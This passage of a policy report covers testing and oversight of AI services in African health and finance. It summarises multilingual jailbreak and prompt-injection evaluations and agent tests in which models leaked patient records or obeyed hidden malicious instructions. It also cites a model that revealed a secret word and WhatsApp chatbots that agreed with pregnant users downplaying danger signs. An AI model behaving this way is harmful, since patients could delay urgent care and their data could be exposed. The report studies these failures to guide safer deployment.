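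*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The network first published the results in June 2025. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into dropping its safeguards). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, Singapore's institute ran the models, and people who knew each language marked the replies as acceptable or not.

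On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of the Swahili replies from at least one model were acceptable. The models had similar trouble in Japanese and Korean, which have far more text available, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

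In some categories, the results depended more on the model than on the language. The two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model produced which results. That information would be useful to Jacaranda Health, whose PROMPTS service runs on an adapted version of Gemma.

Kenya's institute assessed the Swahili replies and described several patterns without giving rates. Sometimes a model began giving illegal instructions before noting that they were illegal. One model promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Other replies repeated the question, answered a different one or switched into English. A user who asked what to do about a hacked tax account received harmless but unhelpful instructions for viewing past transactions.

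The test had one main run and few markers for each language, and some prompts, such as questions about Japanese celebrities, made little sense outside their original culture. It didn't cover Hausa or Amharic. The results are decent evidence that safeguards can weaken in Swahili, but the non-profit in Nairobi can't use them to predict how its own hosted model will behave.

### When a model can act as well as talk

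An *AI agent* is a model that can use software tools to do things such as open files, send emails or move money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's next exercise, which tested agents on fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. The exercise used two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The tools were simulated, so no money moved and no real records leaked.

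The table shows how often each model behaved safely as an agent in Swahili. A model had to refuse an openly malicious task to pass it. In the harmless tasks, it failed if it caused harm or refused to help.

| Swahili task | Number of tasks | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious: fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
| Openly malicious: private information | 29 | 21% | 0% |
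| Harmless, with a hidden malicious instruction: fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless, with a hidden malicious instruction: private information | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| Harmless but easy to mishandle: private information | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

The larger model refused 31 of the 93 openly malicious tasks and the smaller one refused 12. But across both models, the pass rate was about 35% in Swahili and 40% in English, so an English-speaking deployer would have had nearly as much to worry about.

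These results suggest that a clinic takes a much larger risk by connecting a chatbot to its patient records than by using it only to answer questions. In one Swahili task, even the larger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

The failures on harmless tasks are harder to interpret because an agent could fail by leaking data, refusing to help or using a tool incorrectly, and technical failures were common in every language. South Korea's institute therefore recommended reporting refusals separately. Kenya's results from the two exercises don't include the rate at which models refused safe questions, so they can't show how often a model would turn away a pregnant woman with a proper question.

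The smaller model stayed in Swahili in only 74% of tasks. If a reply switches to English halfway through, a patient who reads only Swahili could miss advice to go to hospital.

Both exercises also tried using other AI models as markers, which would make local testing much cheaper. In the chat test, the AI marker disagreed with people on at most about 5% of Swahili replies, although it once failed to recognise "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In the agent test, the two AI markers disagreed with people on 38% and 42% of Swahili tasks. They were usually too lenient, often because they missed that an agent had begun a harmful task before stopping. A deployer might use an AI marker to sort simple replies, but it would be unwise to approve an agent based on an AI marker's results.

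The agent test was small, with one run per model and language. A difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and mistakes in translating the tools caused some of the failures. These problems might explain the gap between Swahili and English, but the gap between the two models is too wide to explain this way.

### Who can repeat the tests?

Adan and colleagues examined what each of ten member institutes did in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya marked replies in one exercise and wrote tasks in the next, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model itself. They note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't.

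The difference matters when a provider releases a new version. Kenya's institute knows what a good Swahili reply looks like, but if it depends on Singapore or Britain to run the test, it also depends on their priorities and timetable. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, money or model access needed for them achieved partial independence at most. The twelve are the better-documented projects from a search of over 200 sources, so they may not represent smaller efforts.

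The chat test would be among the easier tests to repeat. Its prompts and testing software are public and both models are open-weight, so Kenya would mainly need computers and staff.

### Wrong answers about African countries

Models can get facts about a country wrong even when the question is in English. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four open-weight models, two from Western companies and two from Chinese ones, with English questions about national figures on 18 topics, such as AI publications, patents and laws. Of 35,880 answers, 27.4% were within 10% of the recorded figure. Nearly all the rest gave a wrong number, and fewer than one in a thousand were responses that the model did not know.

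Hung calls every figure outside the 10% margin a "confident fabrication", which is a harsh label for an estimate that is off by 12%. But an official in Nairobi who asked one of these models for a figure would get no sign of whether to trust it. The most accurate model, Mistral Large 3, gave wrong figures 61.2% of the time. Asking how a country compared with its region, rather than for the number directly, cut the share of wrong figures from 75.9% to 67.0%.

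Surprisingly, the models were more accurate on Africa (35.1%) than on Europe (24.4%), but this is poor evidence that they know Africa better. Hung attributes the difference largely to the design of the study. His more convincing explanation is that figures on the computing power and size of AI models exist mainly for a few rich countries, and the tested models got almost all of those figures wrong. He also suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers, but it isn't clear why it would, since the margin is proportional.

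The study also did not test medical advice, but it shows that a model can give a fluent, polite answer that is made up. Refusal training aimed at harmful requests would not prevent this.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence from a working service comes from Penda Health, a company whose clinics in and around Nairobi see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

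*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

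Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer history-taking errors. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

Patients' own reports showed less benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

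OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who marked the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Blind marking reduced the risk of bias, but the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can therefore make care seem to improve more than it did.

Penda, the deployer, did most of the work of adapting the model to Kenya. It wrote local guidelines into the model's instructions, adjusted the warnings so that clinicians would not start ignoring them, and stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics did not offer. When the tool slowed down because many clinicians were using it at once, Penda's engineers brought the average response time back under three seconds. Even then, during the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly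 fewer serious warnings unresolved than colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. The gap widened after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers. Another clinic that bought access to the same model without doing this work should not expect the same results.

### What a randomised trial added

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Most of its authors came from research institutions in Kenya and Britain, and three worked at Penda.

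The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). These raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The AI group included 329 of 353 patients at one clinic and only 90 of 675 at another. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial did not establish this.

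In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were again more likely to judge the documented diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to the treatment of high blood pressure, the care of malnourished children or the correct use of antibiotics for fever.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued a red warning. They judged 91.8% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A provider's rule requiring human review therefore does not guarantee good review, because a reviewer who can stop bad advice may also ignore good advice.

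Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers found no causal link to the tool in any of these cases. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

A rare benefit would be just as hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. One clinician's account is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, but a few such cases among thousands of visits for coughs and fevers would barely change the trial's average.

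The model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. That reduction more than covered the cost of the model, but may not cover building the tool, training staff and maintaining it. For a small health system, a cheap tool that improves records and slightly reduces drug spending could be worth having even if its effect on patients' health is too small to measure.

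Neither Penda study tested the kind of service the woman near Kisumu uses. AI Consult reads notes that clinicians type, presumably in English, and never replies to a patient in Swahili. The trial also excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed emergency stabilisation. Most importantly, the model advised a trained person rather than the patient, whereas the hypothetical messaging service sends most of its replies without human review. The trial therefore supports using a model to check a clinician's work, but offers little support for using a messaging service in place of a clinician.

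Both studies used GPT-4o, and providers have since released much more capable models. A newer model might give better advice, but patients could still benefit less if clinicians ignore its warnings or don't have the right medicines.

### What audits and lighter reviews have found

Few African services have been examined as closely as Penda's. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade, none of them a full audit from Sub-Saharan Africa. The total falls to roughly ten to fifteen under their strictest definition, which covers independent, documented examinations of a deployed system's data, behaviour or effects. The Penda trial comes close to meeting that definition, so the absence of full audits from Sub-Saharan Africa depends partly on treating clinical trials as separate from audits.

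There is some reason to keep trials and audits separate. A trial mainly measures whether a service helps on average, while an audit can look for groups that do worse than the average. When Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, it analysed 2,874 records by age and sex. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's high-risk predictions were right 67.9% of the time for men but only 39.3% for women. It also missed deterioration more often in younger women. A maternity service would need to know whether its own model has similar gaps, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

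Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments with GIZ, Germany's development agency, between 2022 and 2026. Ten were wholly or partly about African systems, including a chatbot for government services in Kenya, a tool for spotting cashew disease in Ghana and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. The project teams shared their documents, code and data, and Eticas found risks worth fixing in every system. Many of the fixes were cheap because the projects were still at an early stage. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, Eticas recommended balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing any records.

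Eticas's finding that every system needed work also helps it sell its services. It has published its method, so others can check it, but the thirteen reviews were less thorough than full audits. They also can't show how common these problems are, because all the teams belonged to a programme whose funder had arranged the reviews. Teams that refuse to show anyone their code may well have worse problems.

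One of the assessments covered a service that advises small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its model retrieves information from selected agricultural sources before answering, so it needs to rely less on what it learned in training. The team checked the quality of answers more carefully than many deployers do. They tested answers against a prepared set of questions, measured how well the system found the right material, and had people review sensitive topics.

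The service's preparations for failure were much weaker. It had no structured defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and no incident response plan specific to AI. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, and the assessment examined who was responsible for accuracy, updates and preventing harm once advice reached a farmer. If the service recommended the wrong pesticide dose, its team might have good records of where the answer came from but no agreed way to stop the advice, warn the farmers who had received it, or decide which organisation had to fix the fault.

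## What should a deployer do when no regulator will check?

The farming service's team did not need permission to write an incident plan. The non-profit in Nairobi has similar freedom, because it decides what its AI may answer, pays the nurses and holds the logs. But if nobody inspects the service, outsiders cannot tell careful work from careless work, so the non-profit needs records that a funder, a hospital or a court could read later.

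The table sets out a minimum standard of care in eight steps. No African law requires the whole sequence, although data-protection law already covers parts of it.

| Step | What the deployer does | Record that would show an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether to use AI | Compares it with simpler services | Dated decision, signed by a named person, with the alternatives and the conditions for stopping |
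| 2. Assess impact | Works out who could get hurt and how | List of risks, with an owner and a deadline for each |
| 3. Choose a model and contract | Compares models on its own questions and checks that the terms allow the use | Scores, a copy of the terms on the day of signing, and requests that the provider refused |
| 4. Test locally | Runs real questions through the complete service | Questions, replies, marks, markers' qualifications and the model version |
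| 5. Set human review | Fixes which messages go to a person, and how fast | Staff rota, daily queue sizes and waiting times |
| 6. Tell users | Explains that a machine is replying and how to reach a person | Exact wording in each language, and a check that patients understood it |
| 7. Log and report incidents | Keeps enough to reconstruct any reply, and alerts whoever can fix a fault | Incident register, reports sent and answers received |
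| 8. Plan for change or withdrawal | Retests new versions and keeps a fallback | Retest results, and the date of the last practice run without the model |

### Does the service need AI?

Before choosing a model, the non-profit should compare AI with a menu of fixed answers and with hiring more nurses. Funding can distort this comparison. *Scaling AI for SMEs*, Deshpande and Leering's report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, draws on interviews with South African start-ups, investors and officials. It describes organisations that present themselves as AI-enabled because grant makers and investors prefer such proposals.

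A written decision gives some protection if it includes the result that would lead the non-profit to end the deployment and the improvement it expects, such as cutting the wait for an answer from a day to ten minutes. The non-profit shouldn't promise better health, since even Penda's carefully run tool did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

Kenyan law already requires an impact assessment for the women's data. The non-profit should add the harms that a privacy assessment can miss, mainly wrong advice, needless refusals and delay. It should also consider whether a patient can act on correct advice. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* describes a PROMPTS user with a piercing headache, fever and bleeding whose nearest hospital was two hours away by public transport. For her, advice to "see a doctor today" at four in the afternoon could mean travelling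 after dark. Each risk needs an owner, and at least one owner must have the authority to switch the AI off.

### Which contract terms can a small customer get?

The non-profit can test two or three models on the same few hundred questions before it signs a contract. It should also check that each provider's usage policy allows medical advice.

Deshpande and Leering say that large platforms and cloud providers set their terms unilaterally and that smaller firms bear the cost of complying. Their evidence is about South African firms' access to data and cloud services, but a charity that spends $3,650 a year on a frontier model is probably in a similar position. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on providers' standard terms, not on actual negotiations.

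| Term to seek | Why it matters | What a small customer can realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Gives time to retest | Notice of retirement, usually. Notice of small updates is less certain, so choose a dated version of the model if the provider sells one |
| Test results in the patients' languages | Reveals known weaknesses | Whatever the provider has published. New Swahili tests on request are unlikely |
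| Incident contact | Lets the deployer report a dangerous reply and ask whether others have seen it | A general support or safety address. A named person with a deadline for answering usually takes a larger contract |
| Data limits | Keeps patients' messages out of training and limits how long the provider stores them | A ban on training is common in paid business terms but not in free accounts. A choice of storage country may cost more |
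| Permission for safety tests | Avoids suspension for testing the safeguards | Ordinary accuracy tests, yes. Attempts to break the safeguards need written permission |
| Continued access during a dispute | Keeps patients from losing the service overnight | Very unlikely, so the deployer needs its own fallback |

A local company that resells or builds on the model may agree to more than the American provider would, because it needs the customer. For example, a clinic that subscribes to the non-profit's service could reasonably insist on a named incident contact and the latest Swahili test results. The non-profit should send its own requests to the American provider in writing, even if it expects a refusal. If the provider replies that it has never tested the model in Swahili, the non-profit will know that it has only its own tests to rely on.

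### How many test questions are enough?

Suppose the non-profit runs 300 randomly chosen questions from past messages through the service, and clinicians find no harmful reply. A service that gave harmful replies to 1% of questions would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Under the statistical *rule of three*, the true failure rate after *n* tests with no failures could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

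| Test questions | Highest plausible rate if no reply was harmful | Harmful replies a day at that rate, for 2,000 questions | Highest plausible rate if one reply was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.16% |

A small test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety. Korom and colleagues mention that Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases from the first version of AI Consult. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports no harmful or misleading feedback, apparently in the same audit. On its own, that result would have been compatible with such feedback in up to 3% of cases, though the true rate may be much lower.

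Even a good service, with one harmful reply in 2,000, has only about a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean replies. The non-profit should therefore decide in advance what it will do after one failure. Once it has fixed the fault, it needs to retest with new questions, because the fix may work only on the original ones.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real traffic. If 5% of messages contain a danger sign, a random 300 will include only about 15, and 15 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on the messages that matter most. The non-profit should test at least 300 danger-sign messages separately, with the spelling mistakes and mixed languages that patients use.

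Clinicians can miss harm too. If they notice only 80% of harmful replies, the upper bound on the harmful-reply rate after 300 clean tests rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 25 replies a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

The markers also need a definition of harm before they start. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one of Google's Gemma models answered about 14% of the time when it should have refused, so its failure rate depended heavily on whether the testers counted all such answers or only those they judged harmful. For the messaging service, a workable definition might be any reply that could delay urgent care or lead a patient to take something dangerous.

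### What can a clean test miss?

The same question can get a different answer the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared one run of each prompt with 20 runs on a small Llama model, and the safety verdicts agreed only 92.5% of the time. With three runs, agreement rose to 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of replies even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Both tested refusals, not obstetric advice, so the percentages don't apply to the messaging service, but the non-profit should still follow the practical advice and run each danger-sign question at least three times. Repeats don't replace new questions, because asking 100 questions 30 times produces 3,000 replies but covers only 100 situations.

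Testers should also use the complete service, including its standing instructions, guidelines and filters. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) put 200 questions to 34 models and found far fewer high-risk errors when the models also received clean evidence. A provider's score for the bare model could therefore understate the safety of a service that supplies good guidelines, but it could overstate that safety if the service retrieves the wrong page.

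Most tests score a single answer to a single question, but patients argue back. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play patients in conversations of up to ten exchanges with three working WhatsApp chatbots. One was a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women in Kenya, tested on scenarios that included a pregnant user with a headache and blurred vision. The chatbots usually recognised the emergency at first, but they backed down when the user downplayed it without giving any new medical facts. In one conversation, a user 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less but added that babies sleep a lot, and the Kenyan chatbot agreed that this could be normal.

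The Kenyan chatbot at first held firm in two of nine such scenarios, and in all nine after several rounds of corrections. Better instructions fixed only part of the problem, because the software around the model had been ending conversations when a user wrote "sawa" ("OK") or "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. It also returned a woman to the main menu just before she wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby.

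Several things limit this evidence. An AI model judged the conversations, the lead authors work for the company that makes the testing tool, and an error in the early Kenyan rounds let one conversation leak into the next. Nine scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate. But each round took only a few hours, and a single-question test would have missed all the faults found here. Patients' ratings probably would have missed them too, because a worried woman may well like a reply that tells her to stay at home.

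Blind marking is an inexpensive way for a deployer to reduce bias when evaluating its own models. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) compared the original Llama model with adapted models owned by HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal-health non-profit. Independent Nigerian physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had produced them. This precaution was worth taking because several of the paper's authors work for HelpMum.

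### A test for Nigerian banks and payment apps

*Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) proposes local tests for Nigerian fintech. In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to install automated anti-money-laundering systems. The bank requires yearly audits once the systems are running but does not specify any test before a company buys one.

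Uduimoh and colleagues built a test kit, SafeAlert, to show what such a test could look like. It contains 150 messages for a model to classify as safe, suspicious or scam, and 160 prompts designed to get the model to write scams. The safe messages are modelled on real alerts from institutions such as GTBank and OPay. They tested six models without instructions, with a general safety instruction, and with instructions about Nigerian institutions and fraud.

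Without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8% of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. The general instruction cut this to 39.4%, but the Nigerian instructions raised it to 48.5%. That increase is only six messages out of 66 and may be chance, but it shows why a deployer should test each set of instructions. Llama 3.3 with the Nigerian instructions wrongly flagged only 6.1% of genuine messages but missed about a quarter of the scams, so a bank that looked only at false alarms would have chosen badly.

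Uduimoh and colleagues propose three levels of testing. The lowest tests whether a system can tell genuine local messages from scams. The middle level adds attempts to make the system write scams. The highest, which they would apply to fraud-detection systems, requires all three sets of instructions and a check by someone other than the developer or deployer. They want the central bank to require the results under its existing rules.

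The proposal is based on a review of policy documents and one small demonstration. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, only in English, and one person graded the scam-writing replies. They don't report that any bank or regulator has adopted the levels, so nobody knows whether the levels would reduce fraud or the number of wrongly blocked payments.

Access to the models cost under $2.50 for the whole exercise, which supports the claim that small companies could afford such tests. That figure excludes the work of writing 310 items and marking 2,880 attempts at scam writing. At half a minute each, the marking alone would take 24 hours, but a company testing one model with one set of instructions would have only 160 attempts to mark, which would take about 80 minutes. The message set is public, and researchers can apply for access to the scam prompts.

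### How much can a nurse review?

Suppose the non-profit sends 5% of its 2,000 daily messages to a nurse, who spends three minutes on each. That makes 100 messages and five hours of work a day.

Experience in Kenya suggests that three minutes per message is reasonable but a 5% escalation rate may be too low. According to Hamilton, PROMPTS passes about 30% of its 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions to about a dozen nurses. If all 12 worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would have a little under two minutes per question. AWS reports that before PROMPTS used AI, one agent answered up to 100 questions a day, which is nearly five minutes each. If the invented service also escalated 30% of its messages, at three minutes each, it would need 30 hours of nursing a day instead of five.

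The sorting software can also choose the wrong messages. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a maternal-health assistant for India on 450 made-up questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. It missed 11.5% of the cases that needed care and raised false alarms on 13.3% of the others. It caught 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of cases that needed care the same day.

If 100 of the non-profit's 2,000 messages needed a nurse, then at those error rates about 11 or 12 women a day would get only an AI answer. The nurses would also receive about 250 false alarms, bringing their total to roughly 340 messages and 17 hours of work. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, since many questions are plainly harmless. In a test by Jha and colleagues, only 17 of 781 real questions triggered one of the assistant's prepared safety replies. Experts judged 15 of those 17 decisions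 correct, but their review could not show whether the other 764 questions included emergencies.

A deployer can borrow two ideas from MATRI's design. Clinicians write the replies to danger signs in advance, so the model doesn't improvise. The software checks both the patient's question and the model's draft, and the check on the draft produced 160 of the 263 escalations in the test.

Even if there are only five hours of work, one part-time nurse isn't enough, because some emergencies happen at night. Keeping one nurse on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time staff. If the non-profit can't afford that, a message with a danger sign at 2 a.m. should trigger a clinician-written instruction to go to hospital at once, not a promise that a nurse will reply in the morning.

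A deployer can start with strict review and relax it later. At an earlier stage of PROMPTS, staff checked every suggested reply before it went out, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. If the non-profit launched to one woman in twenty, it would get about 100 questions a day, and nurses could check all the replies in five hours. After 30 days it would have 3,000 marked replies to real questions, enough for the 0.1% test. It could then widen the service and have nurses read 50 randomly chosen AI replies a day.

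Nurses who approve 99 replies out of 100 may stop reading closely. The non-profit can measure this by adding 20 deliberately dangerous drafts to the queue each month, blocking them from reaching patients, and recording how many the nurses catch.

### Telling patients and letting them reach a person

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) propose three principles for autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa. They define these agents as systems that analyse a patient's own data and produce a diagnosis, triage decision or recommendation for someone to act on, with no mandatory human review. The messaging service fits this definition whenever it answers a question about symptoms without a nurse involved.

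The first principle is that patients should learn, in their own language, that a computer analysed their information and that they can ask for human review. The second is that patients and clinicians must have a way to get that review before anyone acts on the result. The third is that the system's explanations should suit the person reading them. A clinician might need test results from similar patients, while a pregnant woman needs to know why her symptoms are urgent.

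Most of this fits in a text message: "A computer wrote this reply. Send 0 for a nurse. Heavy bleeding, bad headache or blurred vision: go to hospital now." After 20 women have received the Swahili version, the non-profit could ask them who wrote the reply, and reword the message if many say "a nurse". It should repeat the notice after enrolment, because users may not have seen it when they were enrolled. Clinic staff used shared devices to register most users of MomConnect, South Africa's national maternal-health service, and Deshpande and Leering found that the programme never confirmed each user's consent individually.

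Brown and Yamoah base their principles on earlier research and on three examples: tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and symptom chatbots in Ghana. They did not interview patients or test the principles, which they call "theoretically grounded hypotheses". Their claim that the Zambian patients lacked information relies on studies that do not discuss the subject, and clinics may have told patients things that researchers did not record.

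Human review on request may be hard to provide. Tanzania uses software to read X-rays largely because it has too few radiologists, so a strict review requirement could stop screening in the places that need it most. A patient who gets a falsely reassuring reply also has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so the right to reach a nurse can't replace automatic escalation of danger signs.

Brown and Yamoah suggest that hospitals and ministries write the principles into their purchasing requirements, which they could do without a new law. Before signing, a hospital could ask the vendor to demonstrate how a patient or clinician can stop the system's output from taking effect.

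### Logging faults and surviving a change of model

If the woman near Kisumu collapses after a reassuring reply, the non-profit has to reconstruct what happened. For each reply, it should keep a pseudonymised log of the time, the patient's message, the model version, the standing instructions in force and whether a nurse saw the reply.

Removing every identifier would go too far. Audere, a non-profit that runs a health chatbot in South Africa, deliberately gives users no unique identifier. Deshpande and Leering point out that this protects privacy but makes it nearly impossible to offer redress if a conversation causes harm. If the chatbot gave one user bad advice about headaches and blurred vision, a code for each user would let Audere find everyone who had asked about those symptoms in the past month and phone those who had received the same advice.

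The incident register should include near misses, such as a dangerous draft that a nurse stopped. The deployer should report serious cases to the provider, the patient's clinic and the funder within a day or two, removing personal details the recipient doesn't need. It must also report breaches of personal data to Kenya's data commissioner. Publishing a yearly count of incidents would let outsiders compare services, though a deployer that looks harder for faults will report more of them.

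The non-profit should practise stopping the AI. Twice a year, it could switch off the AI for an hour without warning the help desk and time how long patients with danger signs wait. If the provider cut off access for a whole day, nurses would need about 95 hours to answer the other 1,900 questions at three minutes each. The fallback therefore has to be simpler, with fixed messages for common questions, an alert to a nurse when a question contains a word from a list of danger words, and a notice that other replies will be slow.

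The non-profit should test each new model version with the danger-sign questions, the long conversations and a fresh random sample before it reaches all patients. Marking 600 replies at two minutes each takes 20 hours, which is manageable within 60 days' notice if the non-profit already has clinicians on call. Marking 3,000 would take 100 hours, which the non-profit could again spread over a small launch in which nurses check every reply.

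### Can small deployers afford this?

A small organisation might reasonably object that only large ones can do all this. Deshpande and Leering report a survey of 200 South African firms that already used AI. Of those with 10 to 49 employees, 44% said they had comprehensive measures to comply with data-protection law, compared with 53% of those with 50 to 249. Interviewees cited lack of money as an obstacle more often than lack of skills or awareness. If many of these firms already cannot comply fully, a longer list of duties could push them out of the market or encourage them to fake the paperwork.

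Duties can grow with the risk. The levels below are illustrative, since no regulator has set such numbers.

| Service | Tests before wide release | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic opening hours and directions | 50 questions, including 20 that ask for health advice it should decline to give | Staff read a weekly sample |
| General pregnancy information from approved texts | 300 random questions and 300 with danger signs | Danger signs go to a nurse, and staff read a daily sample |
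| Advice about a patient's own symptoms | The same, plus long conversations and 3,000 replies from a small launch | A nurse approves every reply during the launch, and afterwards as far as the results and the provider's policy require |

The first service could meet its duties in an afternoon. But a four-person start-up that offers personal medical advice should face the same tests as a larger company, because its patients can be hurt just as badly.

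More than half of the smaller firms in the survey thought that standard templates, technical tools or financial support would help. A shared set of Swahili questions with reference answers would save each deployer from writing its own. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an on-device assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, cites one such resource, a maternal-health benchmark called mamabench. Each deployer would still have to mark its own system's replies, because instructions and guidelines differ. AI markers can do some of this marking, but only after clinicians have checked them. An early version of the AI marker for MATRI agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. The group should keep some questions secret, since providers may train new models on anything public.

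Sharing nurses with other services could save more money. The invented service has five hours of work spread over 24, so round-the-clock nurse cover would be idle for 19 hours a day. Three similar services could share one desk with 15 hours of work a day and split the cost of its four nurses. They would need data-sharing agreements, a common list of danger signs, up-to-date clinic numbers for every area they serve, and a second nurse on call for nights when three emergencies arrive together.

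### When is the right decision not to deploy?

A deployer should not let AI answer questions about symptoms if nobody can respond to an emergency, if no qualified person can read the patients' language, or if the provider's terms forbid the use. The same applies if the AI still mishandles danger signs in new questions after each fix. These conditions hold even when money is short.

The usual reply is that an imperfect service is better than none, which can be true. Suppose 100 women have danger signs and 40 would go to hospital without any advice. If the AI correctly told 88 to go and 80% of them went, about 70 would reach hospital. The AI would falsely reassure the other 12, and about five of them might stay at home when they would otherwise have gone. On these invented figures the service does more good than harm, but the non-profit would be responsible for harm to those five women.

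The comparison also leaves out cheaper options. A poster in the clinic and a fixed weekly text message could tell every enrolled woman which symptoms mean she should go to hospital immediately, without the risk of a model misreading her reply. If that brought 65 of the 100 to hospital, the AI's advantage would shrink to about five women, roughly the number it might wrongly keep at home. The non-profit could then use AI only for questions about diet and appointments, and send every message about symptoms to a nurse or to a reply that clinicians wrote in advance.

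## Who else can hold a foreign provider to account?

The non-profit in Nairobi can keep AI from answering questions about symptoms, but it can't make its American provider test the model in Swahili or explain a dangerous reply. Kenya's regulators have little leverage over the company either. Governments in Asia have tried requiring foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative who is accountable for them, and have blocked a service until its owner agreed to changes. African states could also act together, rely on European or American law, or work with the funders who pay for many AI services on the continent.

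### South Korea's domestic representatives

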